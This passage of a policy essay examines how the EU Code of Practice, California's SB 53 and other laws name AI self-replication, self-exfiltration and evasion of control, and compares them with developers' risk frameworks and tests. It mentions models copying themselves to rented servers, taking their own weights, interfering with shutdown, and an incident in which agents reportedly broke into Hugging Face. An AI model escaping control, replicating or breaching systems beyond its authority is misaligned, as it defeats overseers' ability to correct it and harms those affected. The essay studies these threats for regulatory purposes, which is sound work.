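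Outside researchers could also run the tests. The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than an earlier one. In most cases, a signatory cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. An evaluator with this access could test whether a model can open a cloud account and set up a server, but probably not whether it could take its own weights from the developer's storage.

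### The law as a lagging copy

On a less flattering reading, the laws preserve a concern that was fashionable when drafting began:

1. *Lawmakers took their list of dangers from the concerns of 2023.*

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, two months before Anthropic became the first of the three companies to drop its threshold for autonomous replication. When METR first compared company policies, also in August 2024, it still gave autonomous replication as an example of their thresholds.

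California borrowed the form of those policies, an idea METR had introduced in 2023. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe published frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established, and the legislature made the practice compulsory for large developers. But it did not simply take its list of dangers from earlier work, since the clause on evading control was not in the definition of critical harm in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

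2. *Developers then learned that replication did not need its own threshold.*

When the companies stopped tracking these risks separately, Anthropic thought the capabilities it had first considered did not warrant stronger safeguards, Google DeepMind thought a new section covered most of the risk, and OpenAI thought the threat models were immature. None of them claimed to have found that escaped copies would be harmless. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute has reported that models score much higher on its replication tests, and Anthropic has warned about self-replicating worms. It is therefore doubtful that the developers' later view was the better informed one.

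3. *Lawmakers failed to update their texts.*

The final Code came out three months after OpenAI's change. Its drafters added self-replication to the description of loss of control between December 2024 and July 2025, which suggests that they kept the entry deliberately. California's legislature also kept the control clause when it rewrote the definition of catastrophic risk in September 2025.

A clearer example of lag comes from the experts whom Newsom asked for advice after his veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in June that evidence of loss-of-control risks had grown. They cited OpenAI's "medium" rating for model autonomy from February, although OpenAI had dropped that category in April. They also quoted an OpenAI system card from April, so they had kept up with the company's models.

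*Conclusion: the laws name a danger that the best-informed people have set aside.*

This may be true of recital 110, which nobody has revised since the companies changed their policies. It is not true of the Code or SB 53, which still include the danger even though there was time to remove it. Inertia may be part of the reason, because negotiators rarely reopen a clause that nobody disputes. But there is no direct evidence of that, and the changes to the Code count against it.

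### Different jobs for laws and company policies

OpenAI gives part of the next argument in its compliance framework. It explains that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently because that document is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. The full argument is:

1. *Laws name broad harms, because they must cover many companies and last for years.*

SB 53 fits this description well, since its definition is based on deaths, injuries and damage. The Code fits it less well because, besides its four broad risks, it lists 14 capabilities, some narrow enough to test, and requires tiers that developers can measure. The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by listing particular events, such as interference with a shutdown instruction. Lawmakers can therefore write narrow triggers.

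2. *Developers' policies name measurable triggers.*

On loss of control, the Code now requires more measurement than some developers' own policies do. In 2023, Anthropic counted how many of five tasks a model could complete, but it has since moved to "a strong argument" about sabotage. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control contain no numbers. In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies and found xAI and Magic unusual for their heavy use of numerical benchmarks.

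3. *A developer can change its trigger while the harm stays the same.*

This premise is the most convincing of the three. A developer can change what it tracks and still guard against the same risk, so a law that requires protection from that risk needs no amendment. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a threshold for self-replication with one for stealth.

If developers no longer track self-replication separately, their remaining risk categories need to cover the same dangers. A model that is good at renting servers and starting copies of itself but bad at deception might not reach Google DeepMind's stealth level or OpenAI's higher tiers. Tracking self-replication separately left gaps too, since OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without copying themselves.

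*Conclusion: the laws and the policies do not conflict.*

A developer does not break the Code or SB 53 just by having no threshold for replication. But its policy can comply with both and still miss a harm that the law names, so somebody has to check that the developer's chosen trigger covers that harm. In the EU, the AI Office can do this when it reads a Model Report. SB 53 does not make any agency responsible for judging whether a developer's thresholds are good enough.

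### A category without a test

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, makes a related argument about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica asks whether it would count if a company used a coding agent to improve the software that trains its models. Without a clear and enforceable definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. He says openly that he thinks an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, but a reader who disagrees on both points could still accept the argument. Applied to replication, it becomes:

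1. *The laws contain no threshold for replication and prescribe no test.*

   This is correct. The Code comes closest by requiring measurable tiers for loss of control, but each signatory decides what to measure.

2. *Developers and evaluators have not agreed on a test to fill the gap.*

Tests for self-replication exist, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, but there is no agreement on which score should lead to action or on how well a laboratory score predicts whether copies would survive people trying to remove them. There is even less agreement on loss of control as a whole, since the Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed methods for evaluating it.

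3. *A legal term with no threshold or agreed test changes little.*

How precise a term must be depends on its use. A ban needs a precise term because people have to know what they may not do. The Code and SB 53 require developers to assess, disclose and report, rather than banning self-replication or evasion of control. A vaguer term can be good enough for some of these duties. For example, a company can explain how it would stop a runaway agent without defining exactly when control is lost. Lorica himself would support requiring companies to monitor agents for unauthorised activity and to report serious incidents involving internal models.

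*Conclusion: the words survive in the law, but they change little.*

This is largely right about self-replication but wrong about self-exfiltration. For a model that takes its own weights, the Code specifies sandboxes and sets a five-day reporting deadline, whatever tiers the developer has chosen. It sets no such specific duties for copying in general.

There is also a case for putting the category into law before a test exists. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while waiting for proof may make it too late to prevent the harm. In response, Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. They add that evidence need not mean harm that has already happened, since people can predict that a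 nuclear weapon would be destructive without seeing one explode.

On this view, a vague category is acceptable for a few years if it helps people write a better one. But SB 53 is badly suited to that purpose, because developers rarely have to report an incident that hurts nobody. If a model copied itself to a rented server and sat idle there for a month, evaluators could learn a good deal from the incident about how to test for replication, but California regulators might never hear about it.

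### How independent the government texts are

Someone who thinks the developers were wrong to demote replication might point out that an international scientific report and an EU code both still name it, and that a California statute covers a closely related danger. The strength of this argument depends on whether the three documents reflect independent judgments. If they all rely on the same source, they count as only one piece of evidence.

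The three texts have people and sources in common. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, was one of the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and was one of 24 reviewers of the March 2025 draft of California's expert report. The Code's four main risks take "international approaches" into account, according to the appendix that lists them, but it does not name those approaches. The Code's first draft already included loss of control in November 2024, before the Report's first full edition appeared, so that edition cannot have been the original source, though the interim version published that May could have been.

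The Report's influence on California law is easier to trace. Bommasani and colleagues write that they "build directly upon" it to describe the current capabilities and risks of AI. They follow it in listing loss of control among the dangers for which the evidence is unclear but growing. The legislature then took some of SB 53's findings almost word for word from their report.

| California's expert report, June 2025 | SB 53's findings, September 2025 |
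|---|---|
| "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" | "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" |
| "Adverse event reporting systems enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of AI" | "Incident reporting systems enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence" |
| "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing are key instruments" | "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments" |

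The last row shows that the legislature cut third-party evaluations from the finding. This is significant because they are one way someone outside a company could run a replication test. The act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties, but it does not require them to use any.

The expert report probably also influenced the rules on internal use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the experts' warning about AI systems "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when it explains why developers must give summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state. The same phrase appears in the act, and OpenAI later used it in its compliance framework.

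The control clause, by contrast, was in the bill by March 5, 2025, nearly two weeks before the draft of the expert report came out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the final report encouraged Wiener to add the transparency rules in July. That is plausible, but the clause had been in the bill for four months by then. The Assembly committee writes that SB 53 draws inspiration from SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert report, but it says this while discussing which developers the bill covers, so the remark is weak evidence of where the clause came from. Wiener's drafters may have thought of it themselves or taken it from the same circle of researchers.

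Much of the research behind the Report's 2025 list of dangerous capabilities came from AI companies, and Bommasani and colleagues rely on developers' own reports for evidence that the risks are growing. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment may include feedback from the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An idea can therefore pass from a company's research into a government text and back into a company's compliance framework without anyone testing it again.

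The texts may still be right. The Report's first edition brought together 96 experts and recorded where they disagreed, so it is much more than Bengio's opinion. The texts also define the danger differently, which suggests that they weren't simply copied. Still, they are closer to one independent source than to three, and New York and Illinois add little because they copied California's clause. The experiments at the UK AI Security Institute and Fudan University are better evidence about replication, because researchers there watched models attempt it.

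### Whether control language is too broad or too weak

Critics can object to the laws' wording from opposite directions. One objection is that "evading control" could bring ordinary software under a law about catastrophes. For example, a cautious company might wonder whether a coding agent that ignores an instruction to leave a file alone has evaded its user's control. Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

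SB 53 will rarely cover a case as minor as an altered file, because its harm threshold requires a risk to more than 50 lives. The FRONTIER Act is more open to the objection that it would cover trivial cases, because it would make loss of control reportable without defining it or requiring any harm.

Broad language can also mislead people about what a law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes one reportable incident as "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards". This omits the condition that the model's deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A reader of the summary would expect developers to have to tell California about every agent that deliberately evades a filter. The summary also lists loss of control that causes major property damage as reportable, perhaps because an earlier version of the bill did, but the enacted text does not.

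Newsom also warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. SB 53 has the same weakness. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require more legislation. The worm that Anthropic's researchers described would run on a model far below SB 53's computing threshold.

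Other critics say the law does too little. Center for AI Safety's *AISN 63 California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measures the act against ten principles and finds only partial or vague alignment with them. That result depends on the choice of principles, but the analysis also raises the good question of whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risk.

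A stronger criticism is that the act's duties fall short of its aims. The legislature found that timely reports let the government respond if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. An escape that hurts nobody is an early sign of such capabilities, but developers usually don't have to report it. Supporters can answer that they could only get a modest law, since Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill a year before he signed SB 53.

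Both complaints can be right, because one is about how the law describes the danger and the other is about what developers must do. A duty to report any unauthorised copy that a model starts, whether or not anyone is hurt, would address much of both. The event is specific enough for an engineer to recognise, and the government would learn of it before the copy did any damage. The drawback is that developers would also have to report some harmless copies that engineers deleted within hours.

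### What the record supports

Each reading leads to different expectations about what developers test, what they report and what regulators ask them.

| Reading | Developers' tests | Incident reports | Regulators' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop | Replication tests return | Developers report escapes they could once have kept quiet | Regulators ask for replication results |
| Lagging copy | Replication tests stay rare, with no ill effects | Incidents do not involve copying | Regulators lose interest, and new laws drop the danger |
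| Different jobs | Developers test other routes to loss of control | Reports cover harms and breaches, whatever the method | Regulators ask whether the chosen tests cover the harm |
| Category without a test | Developers repeat the legal words but publish no scores | Developers and regulators disagree about what counts | Regulators ask mainly after something has gone wrong |

The backstop reading fits the evidence on testing poorly. OpenAI left self-replication out of the causes of loss of control in its compliance framework, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to publish a replication result. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of loss-of-control risks before deployment, as the "different jobs" reading predicts. But the framework gives no scores, as one would expect if the category had no real test behind it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the replication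 test has a good substitute or none.

The incident reports favour the backstop reading in Europe but not in California. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack within days of linking it to its own agents, while California's emergency office said that the attack did not meet its threshold. Europe's advantage came from the Code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches, not from the wording on self-replication. The investigators did not report that any model had copied itself, which fits the "lagging copy" reading, but one attack is a small sample. The dispute among lawyers over whether the AI Act applied better fits the "category without a test" reading.

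So far, regulators have asked questions only after something has happened. The AI Office asked OpenAI for details after the attack, and California's Attorney General announced an investigation. This is also consistent with the law naming a risk without setting a test for it, although the Office had little chance to act sooner because its enforcement powers only began in August 2026. Lawmakers are still interested in the broader danger, contrary to the "lagging copy" reading, since New York and Illinois adopted the clause on evading control in 2026. Their laws don't mention self-replication, but the Californian act they copied doesn't either.

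Much of the record is also secret. California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments confidential, and the combined figures it will produce from 2027 may not show whether any model copied itself. In the EU, signatories need only publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may already have privately asked a developer for replication results.

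The public evidence on self-replication best fits the reading that it is a risk category without a test. For loss of control more generally, the evidence does not yet distinguish that reading from the view that laws and policies serve different purposes. Published scores from developers' loss-of-control tests would help most, because they would show whether the companies had replaced the old replication tests with better ones or dropped them without a replacement.
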